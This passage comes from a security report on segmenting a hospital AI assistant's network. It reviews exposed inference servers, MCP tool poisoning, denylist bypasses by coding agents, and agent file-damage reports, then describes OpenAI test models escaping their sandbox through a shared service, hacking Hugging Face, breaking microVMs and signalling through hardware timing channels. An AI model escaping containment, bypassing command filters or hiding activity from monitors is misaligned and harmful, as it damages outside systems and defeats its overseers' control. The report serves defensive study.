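The contestants at Pwn2Own had to break an existing boundary, but many operators leave the boundary out or write a faulty one. Researchers can count some of these cases by scanning the internet, reading public code and collecting users' complaints.

### Inference servers open to the internet

Most published scans look for Ollama, a popular program for running language models on one's own machine. Ollama has no login and by default accepts connections only from the same machine, but changing one setting opens it to other networks. The hospital would need that change if its retriever ran on a separate machine, and without a firewall rule the change might also let in strangers. According to LeakIX's *12,000 Ollama Instances Exposed* (2026), users have asked for a built-in login since 2023, but the developers rejected working code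 for one and recommend putting a proxy in front of Ollama.

*Mapping the Landscape of LLM Deployment in the Wild* (Hou, Han and colleagues, 2026) searched FOFA, an index of internet-facing services, for 15 AI-related programs. Censys' *Ollama Drama* (2025) used a single day of the company's own scans. SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers*, a joint project with Censys, added up many months of scans.

| Count by | Date | Ollama servers | What the number counts | Check for decoys |
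|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hou and colleagues | 20 April 2025 | 155,423 | Each combination of address and port in the index | Hand checks of samples, for misidentified software |
| Censys | One day in September 2025 | 21,100, reduced to 10,600 | Hosts | Dropped hosts with more than 45 services |
| SentinelLABS | 293 days in 2025 | 175,108 | Every host seen at least once | None described |
| LeakIX | February 2026 | 12,269 | Servers with no password | None described |

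The largest number is a running total. If 10,000 servers are online at any time and each gets a new internet address every 30 days, a scanner that counts addresses for 300 days will find 100,000. SentinelLABS saw 36 percent of its hosts only once, and a core of about 23,000 accounted for most of the observations.

Only 32,355 of the 155,423 FOFA entries, or 21 percent, used Ollama's standard port, whereas Censys found nearly three-quarters of its servers there. Decoys, which are fake servers that security researchers set up to attract attackers, may account for part of the difference. Censys became suspicious of its first count because more than half of the hosts were in one Amazon network, where over 70 percent of hosts ran 49 or more services. No host at Hetzner, another large hosting company, ran more than 26. A decoy that imitates Ollama on 50 ports adds one to a count of hosts but 50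 to a count of entries like Hou and colleagues'. Their manual checks found that 2.8 percent of entries were the wrong software, but such checks could miss a convincing decoy.

Their overall total of 320,102 exposed "LLM services" is also broad. It includes 24,531 Jupyter notebooks, which many programmers use without a language model, and 6,206 entries under one domain name that led to just two addresses.

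An open port does not prove that a stranger can use the model. Censys sent two harmless questions to its 10,600 hosts, and about 1,500, or 14 percent, answered at least one. In Hou and colleagues' tests, about 14 percent of Ollama services revealed details of their models without a login. The paper gives inconsistent figures for the share of unauthenticated requests that Ollama services answered overall, over 35 percent in one place and over 10 percent in another. Open WebUI and Gradio, which provide web pages for using a model, answered fewer than 0.1 percent of them. This gap suggests that a product's default settings matter a great deal.

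Exposure also makes old flaws easier to exploit. LeakIX estimated that roughly 1,000 of the 12,269 exposed servers it found ran a version with a known flaw that could let an attacker take over the machine.

These scans did not cover vector databases or MCP servers, so they can't be used to estimate how many are open. SentinelLABS found hosts with both a chat model and an embedding model, which suggests retrieval. It also found that 48 percent of hosts advertised the ability to call plugins. That figure probably overstates the danger, because the label means that a model can write a plugin call, which another program would still have to execute.

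### What strangers do with an open server

For *OllamaDrama*, Elzer, Johansen and Vasilomanolakis (2026) ran four imitation Ollama servers for 84 days, ending on 20 September 2026, with two in a commercial data centre and two on a university network. The servers received 290,887 requests from 2,793 addresses, an average of 866 per server per day. This average is misleading because one address sent 63,690 requests to a single server, while the typical address sent two or three.

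About 79 percent of requests asked only for the software version or a list of models. Research scanners such as Censys send the same kinds of requests, so a large share of the traffic may have been harmless. A few visitors tried to read stored credentials, install cryptocurrency miners or replace a model with an altered copy. Another 45 addresses made 3,832 attempts to download models onto the servers.

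The decoys had no real model and no neighbouring machines, so the experiment shows that attackers find open servers but not how far they would get from one. Decoys like these could also inflate the scans' counts of real servers. They offer few services and give some reply to any question, so they would probably pass both of Censys' checks.

### Flaws in published MCP servers

For MCP servers, researchers have mostly examined public source code. *Model Context Protocol (MCP) at First Glance* (Hasan, Li and colleagues, 2025) covers 1,899 open-source servers. It found conventional vulnerabilities in 7.2 percent (about 137) and, in a separate check, tool poisoning in 5.5 percent (about 104). Tool poisoning means hiding instructions in a plugin's description, and the time server that got past AgentBound used this method. The study also found "code smells", which are signs that code will be hard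 to maintain, in 66 percent of servers, but most of these give an attacker nothing to exploit.

*Agent Smith in Action* (2026) describes an automated analysis of 10,121 servers offering 90,200 plugins, which reported 27,123 possible flaws. The researchers examined 150 of the reports and confirmed 124 by running the code in a sandbox. If those 150 were typical, about 22,400 of the reports are correct. Some flaws appear only when plugins are combined, such as when one can write a file and another can run it. Reviewing each plugin alone would miss this flaw, but running the two in separate sandboxes with no shared folder should prevent it.

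Officially recorded vulnerabilities are far fewer. *Tracing MCP Security Vulnerabilities* (2026) found 24 among 119 candidate records in the CVE catalogue; many of the other records used "MCP" to mean something else. *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions* (2026) collected 53, in 45 servers. A flaw usually gets a CVE entry only if somebody investigates and reports it, which few people will do for an obscure project. Automated searches include obscure projects, but many of those may have no users. Neither method shows how many flawed servers are running in places like the hospital, or with what permissions.

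### Why lists of forbidden commands fail

Coding agents usually block shell commands on a denylist, run those on an allowlist, and ask the user about the rest. Chen and Lin (2026), in *One Goal, Many Commands*, argue that the denylist provides most of the protection, since users approve 93 percent of the requests they see. That figure alone doesn't prove that users are careless, because careful users would also approve 93 percent of requests if that many were harmless.

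Chen and Lin collected 1,709 denylists from public projects on GitHub that use Claude Code, Codex or OpenCode. A language model proposed other commands that might have the same effect as a blocked one. Their system ran each proposal in a sandbox and counted it as a bypass only if the effect occurred. The evaluation took three hours and cost $25 in model fees, which an attacker could easily afford.

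They tested seven file operations, such as reading, deleting and copying. Depending on the operation, 69.0 to 98.6 percent of the lists that blocked it in one form left at least one other way to do it. (Rashidi's survey describes these figures as varying by class of bypass, but they vary by operation.) Even a list built into one of Claude Code's modes missed a program found on practically every Linux machine.

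Little-known commands were more likely to be missing. Authors also seem to leave out versatile programs on purpose because they need them for ordinary work. The missing commands' short public help pages often described the operation the author wanted to stop, so these commands were mostly not obscure tricks.

The test is strict in two ways. A list fails if it misses a single command, which is fair against an attacker who controls the agent. It is less fair for an agent that makes an honest mistake, because the agent may well first try a common command that the list blocks. Chen and Lin also guess what each list was meant to prevent. If somebody blocks a program because it can run code, they may count the list as an attempt to prevent file creation or deletion in general.

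Making the lists longer is not a practical fix. The average list needed 217 more commands to stop an agent from reading a file. If an author has a 99 percent chance of remembering each one, the chance of remembering all 217 is 0.99²¹⁷, or about 11 percent. Any newly installed program may add another command to block.

A rule about effects avoids the problem because every ordinary program must go through the kernel to open a patient's file. One rule enforced there covers all 217 commands and any program installed later. The rules should specify which files the plugin runner may open and refuse all others, in line with Saltzer and Schroeder's fail-safe defaults.

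A list of permitted commands is a weaker control because one command can do many things depending on its arguments. Even a harmless-looking build command can run whatever code the project's files contain. The rule has to specify the permitted effect, such as reading one folder or connecting to one address.

### Reports of agents damaging files

Zhong and colleagues collected 290 misuse reports, covering 13 agent products from February 2024 to March 2026, for their work on YoloFS, a file system that holds an agent's changes for review. They took 205 of the reports from GitHub issues and the rest from social media, product forums, blogs and a vulnerability database. They classed 158 as confirmed harm, 49 as demonstrated attacks and 83 as weaknesses with no demonstrated harm.

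A report can have several causes, so the numbers in the table overlap.

| Cause | Reports out of 290 |
|---|---|
| A policy, command filter or sandbox failed to protect the files | 147 |
| The model did something other than what the user wanted | 130 |
| A fixed policy was too loose or too strict for the task | 130 |
| The user had turned on automatic approval | 80 |
| The model ignored or lost an instruction | 56 |
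| The approval request did not show what would happen | 31 |
| Prompt injection | 21 |

Prompt injection was a factor in only 7 percent of the reports. The usual danger in them was an agent that misunderstood its task. Forty-two percent of the incidents and attacks involved harm outside the project folder, which a sandbox limited to that folder could have reduced. Where the outcome was known, 40 percent caused data loss or a leak that nobody could fully reverse.

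Theft is probably underrepresented, because users usually notice and complain when they lose a folder but may never find out that a password has leaked. Security researchers discovered the problem in the reports where the affected user remained unaware.

The reports also cannot be used to rank the products. Claude Code appears in 97 reports and Copilot in 28, but nobody knows how many hours people used each or how readily their users post complaints. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026), a separate collection that mixes real incidents with research demonstrations, warns that its categories are not an estimate of real-world risk.

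### How many agents run in a sandbox

None of these studies surveyed organisations on whether they sandbox their agents or restrict outgoing connections. The products' default settings are indirect evidence. Of six coding agents that Zhong and colleagues compared, Codex and Cursor sandbox shell commands by default, but offer to run a command outside the sandbox if the command fails inside it. Claude Code, Gemini CLI and VS Code Copilot leave the sandbox off until the user enables it, and OpenCode has none. Many users keep the defaults, so a large share of coding agents probably run without a sandbox of their own. A company could still run the whole agent in a container or virtual machine, which these defaults would not show.

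A useful survey would sample organisations at random and ask for their settings instead of their opinions. It would ask separately whether they have a sandbox, whether every command runs in it, and whether they restrict the agent's network access, since an agent confined to one folder can still send that folder's contents anywhere if its network access is unrestricted.

### Field counts beside laboratory tests

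Laboratory tests of isolation usually begin with a correct configuration. For example, Arceo and Narsing assumed accurate ownership labels, and AgentBound's protection depends on the user approving the right folders. Chen and Lin's results give reason to doubt that real configurations are correct, because most of the denylists they tested did not fully block what they appeared to forbid. A hospital can therefore expect less protection than a laboratory reports until someone has checked its settings.

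However, public projects may not resemble a hospital's. Of the 1,709 denylists, 1,629 came from projects with fewer than 100 stars, GitHub's measure of popularity, and many of those may be experiments or hobby projects. Only 11 denylists came from projects with at least 1,000 stars. They had the lowest failure rates for four of the seven operations, but they are too few to show whether professional teams write better denylists.

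Laboratory attackers also tend to be more capable than the visitors in Elzer and colleagues' logs, most of whom only checked what was running. The logs show routine internet traffic better than experiments such as Nasr and colleagues' adaptive attacks do, but a determined attacker's first visit may look much like anyone else's.

The 290 misuse reports cannot be turned into a failure rate because nobody knows how many agent sessions lie behind them, whereas laboratory researchers know how many attempts they made. A low count in a scan can be just as hard to interpret. *Revisiting and Expanding the IPv6 Periphery* (2026) reports only one confirmed Ollama server among the home and edge devices studied, and cautions against treating that as evidence that such exposure is rare.

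Scans from outside also miss private networks. If the hospital's firewall blocks incoming connections, its inference server will appear in none of these counts, even if all seven components can freely contact one another inside the network. The scans therefore measure how often operators expose services to the internet, but not how well they restrict connections between internal components. The hospital could check its own segmentation by trying every connection from each component and comparing those that succeed with the six that its design permits.

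## Network segmentation in official guidance and operators' reports

A firewall can enforce the six connections drawn as arrows on a diagram only if its rules specify the port for each one, the number that identifies a service on a machine. The receiving component also needs to identify the calling program and the member of staff it is acting for.

### The hospital's network policy

The policy below adds an eighth component, an egress proxy, which makes every outside request on behalf of the plugin runner. The port numbers are common defaults, used only as examples.

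| From | To | Port | Identity the caller must prove |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff computers | Gateway | 443 | The staff member's login |
| Gateway | Retriever | 8443 | Gateway's certificate and the staff member's token |
| Retriever | Vector database | 5432 | Retriever's certificate and the token |
| Retriever | Document store | 443 | Retriever's certificate and the token |
| Retriever | Inference server | 8000 | Retriever's certificate and the token |
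| Inference server | Plugin runner | 8443 | Inference server's certificate and the token |
| Plugin runner | Egress proxy | 3128 | Plugin runner's certificate and the token |
| Egress proxy | Secrets store | 8200 | Egress proxy's certificate and the token |
| Egress proxy | Calendar and email services | 443 | The staff member's credential for that service |
| Anything else | Anything else | Any | None; the firewall blocks the attempt and logs it |

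The token is a signed, short-lived statement of who asked the question. Only the gateway can issue a valid one, but an intruder in the retriever could misuse the tokens of people using the assistant at that moment.

The ingestion program needs its own identity and two more rows, one to read the document store and one to write to the vector database. No row lets a component download software. Engineers would instead build each component's image on a separate machine and replace the running copy, so that no shared update server connects all the components. The build machine then needs strong protection.

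With the proxy in place, an attacker who controls the plugin runner has to take over the proxy before getting a password, whereas in the old design the plugin runner could request one directly. The proxy does make the plugin runner look slightly worse by the earlier measure of reachability, because an attacker there can now reach two components, the proxy and, through it, the secrets store.

### How a component proves its identity

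Firewalls usually identify a component by its network address, which is unreliable when containers restart often. If the retriever restarts with a new address, the plugin runner may later get the old address and any permissions the firewall still attaches to it.

Certificates avoid this problem. The hospital runs a small certificate authority, which gives each component a signed statement linking its name to a private key that only that component holds. With ordinary TLS, the encryption that websites use, only the server proves its identity. Mutual TLS requires proof from both sides:

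1. The retriever contacts the vector database, which sends its certificate and signs part of the exchange with its private key.
2. The retriever checks the signature, the name and the expiry date, and confirms that the hospital's authority issued the certificate.
3. The retriever sends its own certificate and signature, and the database makes the same checks.
4. The database looks up the retriever's name in the policy. It accepts a search but refuses a write.

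The two programs also agree on a fresh key and encrypt everything they exchange.

Mutual TLS prevents the plugin runner from posing as the retriever. It doesn't help once an attacker controls the retriever, because the attacker can use the retriever's certificate without taking it off the machine. The firewall is still necessary because a server has to process part of an unknown client's message before it can reject the certificate, and the code that does this may have a flaw. Certificates can also protect a program that has no login, such as Ollama, if a small proxy in front of it requires a client certificate.

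### Private endpoints and name lookups

If the hospital rents its document store from a cloud company, the retriever normally needs a route to the internet. A private endpoint gives the rented service an address inside the hospital's network, so the hospital can remove that route. The endpoint should lead only to the hospital's account, because an intruder with an account on the same service could otherwise copy letters into it.

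Name lookups are easier to overlook. Before a program connects to a service by name, it queries a name server for the address. If that server doesn't have the answer, it forwards the query, which may reach a server run by the name's owner. A lookup can therefore carry information out of a network even if the firewall blocks every direct connection.

The assistant's internal components need to resolve only one another's names, which a fixed list on each machine can supply. Only the egress proxy has to look up outside names, and it needs just those of the calendar and email services.

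### A proxy that adds the credentials

Suppose the pharmacist asks the assistant to add a medication review to the ward's calendar.

1. The plugin runner sends the request to the proxy with its certificate and the pharmacist's token, but without a calendar password.
2. The proxy checks that the policy allows this kind of request, such as adding one entry to one ward's calendar.
3. It deletes any credential already in the request, gets the pharmacist's from the secrets store and adds that.
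4. It opens its own encrypted connection to the calendar service and forwards the request.
5. It removes the credential from the reply, if it appears there, and passes the reply back.

Maiti's agents and Docker's sandbox both rely on this type of proxy. Without the second step, the proxy would be a confused deputy, applying the pharmacist's authority to any request the plugin runner sends.

The deletion in the third step deals with attackers who have their own account at a permitted service. MITRE's *ATLAS* (2020), a catalogue of attacks on AI systems that MITRE still updates, describes such a case. The SesameOp malware, which Microsoft's incident responders investigated in 2025, received commands and sent results through OpenAI's ordinary API. An allowlist that permitted OpenAI would have let this traffic through. A proxy that replaced every credential with the victim's own would probably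 have broken the channel, unless the attacker could also read the victim's account.

Another case in the catalogue is harder to stop. Somebody published a plugin for the email service Postmark under the company's name, waited until it had over 1,000 downloads a week, and then released a version that sent the publisher a hidden copy of every email. Because the plugin contacted the right service with the right credential, a proxy would have caught it only by checking each message's recipients, much as CaMeL's policies do. To do that, the proxy has to read the unencrypted messages, which makes it an attractive target.

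In October 2026, researchers at the security company AIR reported that the allowlist in the commercial product Vercel Sandbox could let an agent leak data to an unapproved server (Smalley, 2026, *Sandbox vulnerability gives rogue AI agents a path to escape*).

### What official guidance asks for

*Zero Trust Architecture* (2020), from the US standards agency NIST, predates today's AI assistants but contains most of the principles behind the hospital's table. Its main rule is that a request should not be trusted merely because it comes from inside the network. A policy engine decides whether to allow each session, and an enforcement point in front of the resource carries out the decision. NIST warns that anyone who takes over the policy engine can undermine the whole arrangement. The document also mentions the risk that an attacker could induce a software agent to do something the attacker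 has no right to do, which is the confused-deputy problem now seen in AI agents.

NIST began work in 2025 on overlays for AI. An overlay is a selection of controls from NIST's general catalogue of security controls, adapted to a use such as running a single agent or several agents together. It would mainly save the hospital the work of deciding which controls apply to its assistant.

*ATLAS*, which deals with AI more directly, warns that intruders may move towards vector databases, notebooks and training pipelines, and that agents are valuable targets because they often have more permissions than ordinary users. It lists segmentation as mitigation AML.M0032. According to PromptRiskDB, a website that republishes the record, this mitigation applies to six techniques, including misusing one plugin to affect other components or collect sensitive data.

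The record marks these two techniques "demonstrated". That label describes the attack, not whether segmentation stops it. *ATLAS* also labels each case study as an incident or an exercise. Of cases 42 to 54, five are incidents and eight are exercises by researchers. An incident may have done no harm. In one of the five, an attacker got destructive instructions for an AI agent into an official release of Amazon's coding extension, but an error in the code prevented them from running.

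Microsoft's cloud security benchmark recommends giving each agent function only the permissions it needs, so that an attacker who compromises one function cannot move to other systems. For the underlying platform, it lists network controls, managed identities for applications and encryption of stored data. As evidence, it cites *ATLAS* and similar catalogues and gives invented examples in which the controls succeed. In one, a customer-service chatbot "successfully blocks prompt injection attempts", but the benchmark describes no test.

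The benchmark also rates safety instructions in the system prompt as a "must have", the same rating it gives to approving models before use. The system-prompt experiments described earlier support a much lower rating.

OWASP, a non-profit group of security practitioners, publishes a list of ten risks for language-model applications and another for agents. The 2025 list for applications includes weaknesses in vector databases, for which OWASP recommends partitions and permission checks. It also includes "excessive agency", which means giving a model more functions, permissions or independence than its task requires. The list for agents, published in December 2025, recommends running plugins in sandboxes and allowing them to contact only approved destinations. Both lists are based mainly on practitioners' judgement and illustrate the risks with attack scenarios, many of them hypothetical.

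Government agencies give similar advice in more general terms. *Guidelines for Secure AI System Development* (2023), led by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre and the US agency CISA, recommends that developers separate environments that hold sensitive code or data. *Deploying AI Systems Securely* (2024), led by the US National Security Agency with CISA, the UK centre and other partners, advises keeping model weights in a separate, highly restricted zone. David C's rule about dropping privileges, in a later post for the UK centre, is more specific.

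None of these documents reports a trial comparing a segmented network with a flat one. Their agreement is also weaker evidence than it looks, because they build on one another. For example, Microsoft cites *ATLAS* and OWASP and maps its controls to NIST's catalogue. The advice is still sound, since it follows from least privilege and from the failures at SAP and Replicate, but a hospital can't use it to estimate how many attacks a given rule would stop.

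The advice may also be falling behind. The UK's AI Security Institute states in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) that rapid progress has outpaced several of the practices developers use to manage risk. The institute wants to develop better practices with the industry and does not plan to make them compulsory.

### Upload limits for model weights

Limiting outgoing bandwidth can help protect a large model because its weights take a long time to copy over a slow connection. RAND, a US research organisation, recommended in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) that developers physically limit the bandwidth between the networks that hold the weights and the outside world. In 2025, Anthropic adopted limits on outgoing traffic as one of more than 100 security controls for its most capable model. It expected these limits eventually to make it very difficult to copy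 the weights out before anyone noticed, even for an attacker who had broken into much of the system.

At a limit of 10 megabits per second, one terabyte (8 trillion bits) takes 800,000 seconds, or about nine days, to transfer out. The same limit protects other data very differently.

| What the thief takes | Size | Time at 10 megabits per second |
|---|---|---|
| Weights of a very large model | 1 TB | 9.3 days |
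| The same weights, rounded to a quarter of the size | 250 GB | 2.3 days |
| Weights of a small model | 16 GB | 3.6 hours |
| 100,000 patient letters of 50,000 characters each | 5 GB | 67 minutes |
| One such letter | 50 KB | 0.04 seconds |

An ordinary answer of 4,000 characters is about 32,000 bits, so the link could carry more than 300 of them every second under the limit. A model developer can therefore set the limit low without slowing its service. But the limit has to apply to all exits combined, since a thief with two such links needs only half the time. It also only helps if someone monitors the traffic during those nine days.

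Upload limits are a minor measure for the hospital, and strict rules on where data can be sent are more important. If the hospital runs a public model, the weights are not secret, and a thief could copy a large share of the letters before an administrator notices unusual traffic.

### OpenAI's network controls before and after July 2026

*Securing Research Infrastructure for Advanced AI* (2024) describes OpenAI's research network. OpenAI blocked outgoing connections by default, except those on a list. Private endpoints removed the need for many internet routes, which kept the list short. OpenAI also ran containers in gVisor for some higher-risk tasks.

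A deny-by-default rule covers only what a sandbox can contact directly. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that in July 2026, models the company was testing got out of their isolated environment through a shared service with internet access, then broke into systems at Hugging Face.

In August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) set stricter rules for research on its most capable models. *OpenAI cuts live internet from all frontier model training* (Constantin, 2026) reported a further change that OpenAI made in October. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* set out the full scheme in November, and the Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (日本時事新聞, 2026) gives the details.

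| Month | Requirement | How it works |
|---|---|---|
| August | Stronger sandboxes | They also cover software that an attacker could take over through a model's output |
| August | No single compromise opens the internet | An intruder must defeat at least two separate controls |
| August | Fewer shared services | OpenAI removed those it considered potentially vulnerable |
| August | Fewer standing privileges | Fewer accounts keep powerful permissions all the time |
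| October | No live internet in frontier training | Models search a stored copy of the web |
| November | Three layers of isolation | A restricted sandbox, a virtual machine, and a barrier around the whole group of machines |
| November | A halt within 35 seconds | A central system stops the model's output, whatever program a researcher has written |

The hospital's policy breaks the rule about a single compromise. The plugin runner, which may run hostile code, can contact the egress proxy, and the proxy can contact the internet. Anyone who took over the proxy could therefore reach the internet, as the models did through OpenAI's shared service. The hospital could fix this by adding a second firewall between the proxy and the internet, run by a different administrator, that permits only the calendar and email services. An intruder who took over the proxy could then reach only those two services,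 but could still misuse the mailboxes.

OpenAI's new rules did not prevent another failure. On 20 September, a model in training reached an outside chatbot through a misconfigured name server. According to 日本時事新聞, monitoring detected this within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but OpenAI took about two and a half hours to stop the work. Its August rules gave staff 30 minutes to rule out a false alarm or pause the activity, at least for the most serious alerts. Afterwards, OpenAI blocked the route in two independent layers.

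The 35-second limit counts only from the order to halt. At 10 megabits per second, about 875 of the 100,000 patient letters in the table could leave in 35 seconds, but all of them could leave in less than half of the two and a half hours that OpenAI took. The time people take to decide therefore matters far more than the shutdown's last few seconds. OpenAI's system also stops the models if the central control fails. A hospital could build its egress proxy the same way, so that it blocks requests when the policy check breaks.

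OpenAI then used teams of its strongest models to attack the new barriers. Constantin reports that some combined several bugs to escape from microVMs. Others sent signals between separate machines through the timing of shared hardware, a covert channel of the kind Lampson described in 1973. OpenAI sent fixes to gVisor, Docker's container engine, the Linux kernel and Kata Containers, which runs containers inside small virtual machines. It found no easy escape that its monitors would miss, but it expects future models to find previously unknown flaws.

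These tests are more demanding than most in the published research on sandboxes, whose designers seldom test them against an attacker that adapts. But the company was testing its own defences. Two outside organisations, METR and Redwood Research, investigated the July incident, but they studied the models' behaviour, not the new network.

### What the stricter rules cost OpenAI

OpenAI paused one form of training on its latest models for two weeks in the summer. In late August, its largest planned run was still on hold, along with a significant number of smaller jobs that did not yet meet the new standard. After the September failure, OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models for another 11 days. Monitoring adds roughly 20 percent to the computing power needed to run the monitored models. Experts interviewed for Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*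 (2026) estimated that the computing used to investigate the July incident cost between $4 million and $15 million.

OpenAI has not separated the cost of the network rules from the cost of monitoring and extra safety training, so other operators cannot use these figures to budget for segmentation alone. Much of the delay came from changing a large network while researchers were using it. A hospital that writes its ten-row table before installing the assistant would avoid most of that work.

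The strictest rules also apply only to research. Once OpenAI's employees start using a new model in their daily work, the model can reach the internet, the company's internal messages and its source code. OpenAI then relies more on the model's training, filters and monitoring. This stage most resembles the hospital's situation, since an assistant with no access to other systems would be useless there too.

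### Two readings of the July incident

Many of the facts suggest an ordinary failure to separate systems. Sandboxes meant to be isolated from one another could all write to one service that could contact the internet. Saltzer and Schroeder advised against such sharing in 1975, in their principle of least common mechanism. OpenAI also missed several chances to react. An internal team saw a model get unapproved internet access in late May. On 27 June, a monitoring tool reported suspicious activity, but the staff on call decided that the evaluation could continue, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) also emphasizes gaps in monitoring and governance.

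OpenAI had a better monitoring system but did not run it on these evaluations. It estimates that the system's current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the models broke into Hugging Face. The delay also shows that an upload limit alone can't protect model weights when detection is slow. Fifty-four days passed between the first unintended internet access on 26 May and the alert on 19 July that led OpenAI to stop the evaluations. A link capped at 10 megabits per second could carry 5.8 terabytes in that time, although OpenAI does not report that anyone took a model's weights.

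Other experts conclude that standard network restrictions no longer suffice for testing the most capable models. In *Frontier AI Testing Needs Stronger Isolation After OpenAI Hugging Face Hack* (Alspach, 2026), Harpreet Sidhu of the consulting firm Accenture argues that such tests now need a true air gap, meaning machines with no physical connection to the internet or to other systems. Accenture sells security services, but the incident supports his argument. The models used previously unknown flaws in a service that many careful companies would also have allowed. After OpenAI rebuilt the service, the models regained internet access within days. OpenAI (2026) also disclosed that models had gone beyond the intended boundaries in tests by two outside partners, so the problem was not limited to one company's network.

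An air gap would be difficult to maintain. OpenAI considers full isolation impossible for now because its tests need some outside connections to run and to let people monitor them. Each connection would still need the same careful rules. An air gap also would not stop models on the same machines from signalling to one another.

Both readings can be true. Giving a shared service internet access was a design mistake that a reachability graph would have revealed, and ordinary attackers could have exploited it too. But more capable models find such mistakes faster and can combine several small ones, so networks need to have fewer of them. The October tests are the best evidence so far on whether good segmentation is enough. The models broke individual layers, including microVMs, which supports the second reading. But OpenAI reports that they found no easy, unmonitored way out. This suggests that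 several independent layers with close monitoring can still contain today's models, as long as people respond in time.

The hospital's assistant is less likely to attack its own network than a model in such a test. OpenAI had switched off safeguards for the evaluation, and later found that ChatGPT's normal software and instructions can reduce its models' tendency to attack infrastructure more than a hundredfold. But OpenAI also expects many other models, including ones anyone can download, to reach similar abilities soon. Intruders could then use them against hospitals, finding and exploiting within hours a forgotten firewall rule that once might have gone unnoticed for years.
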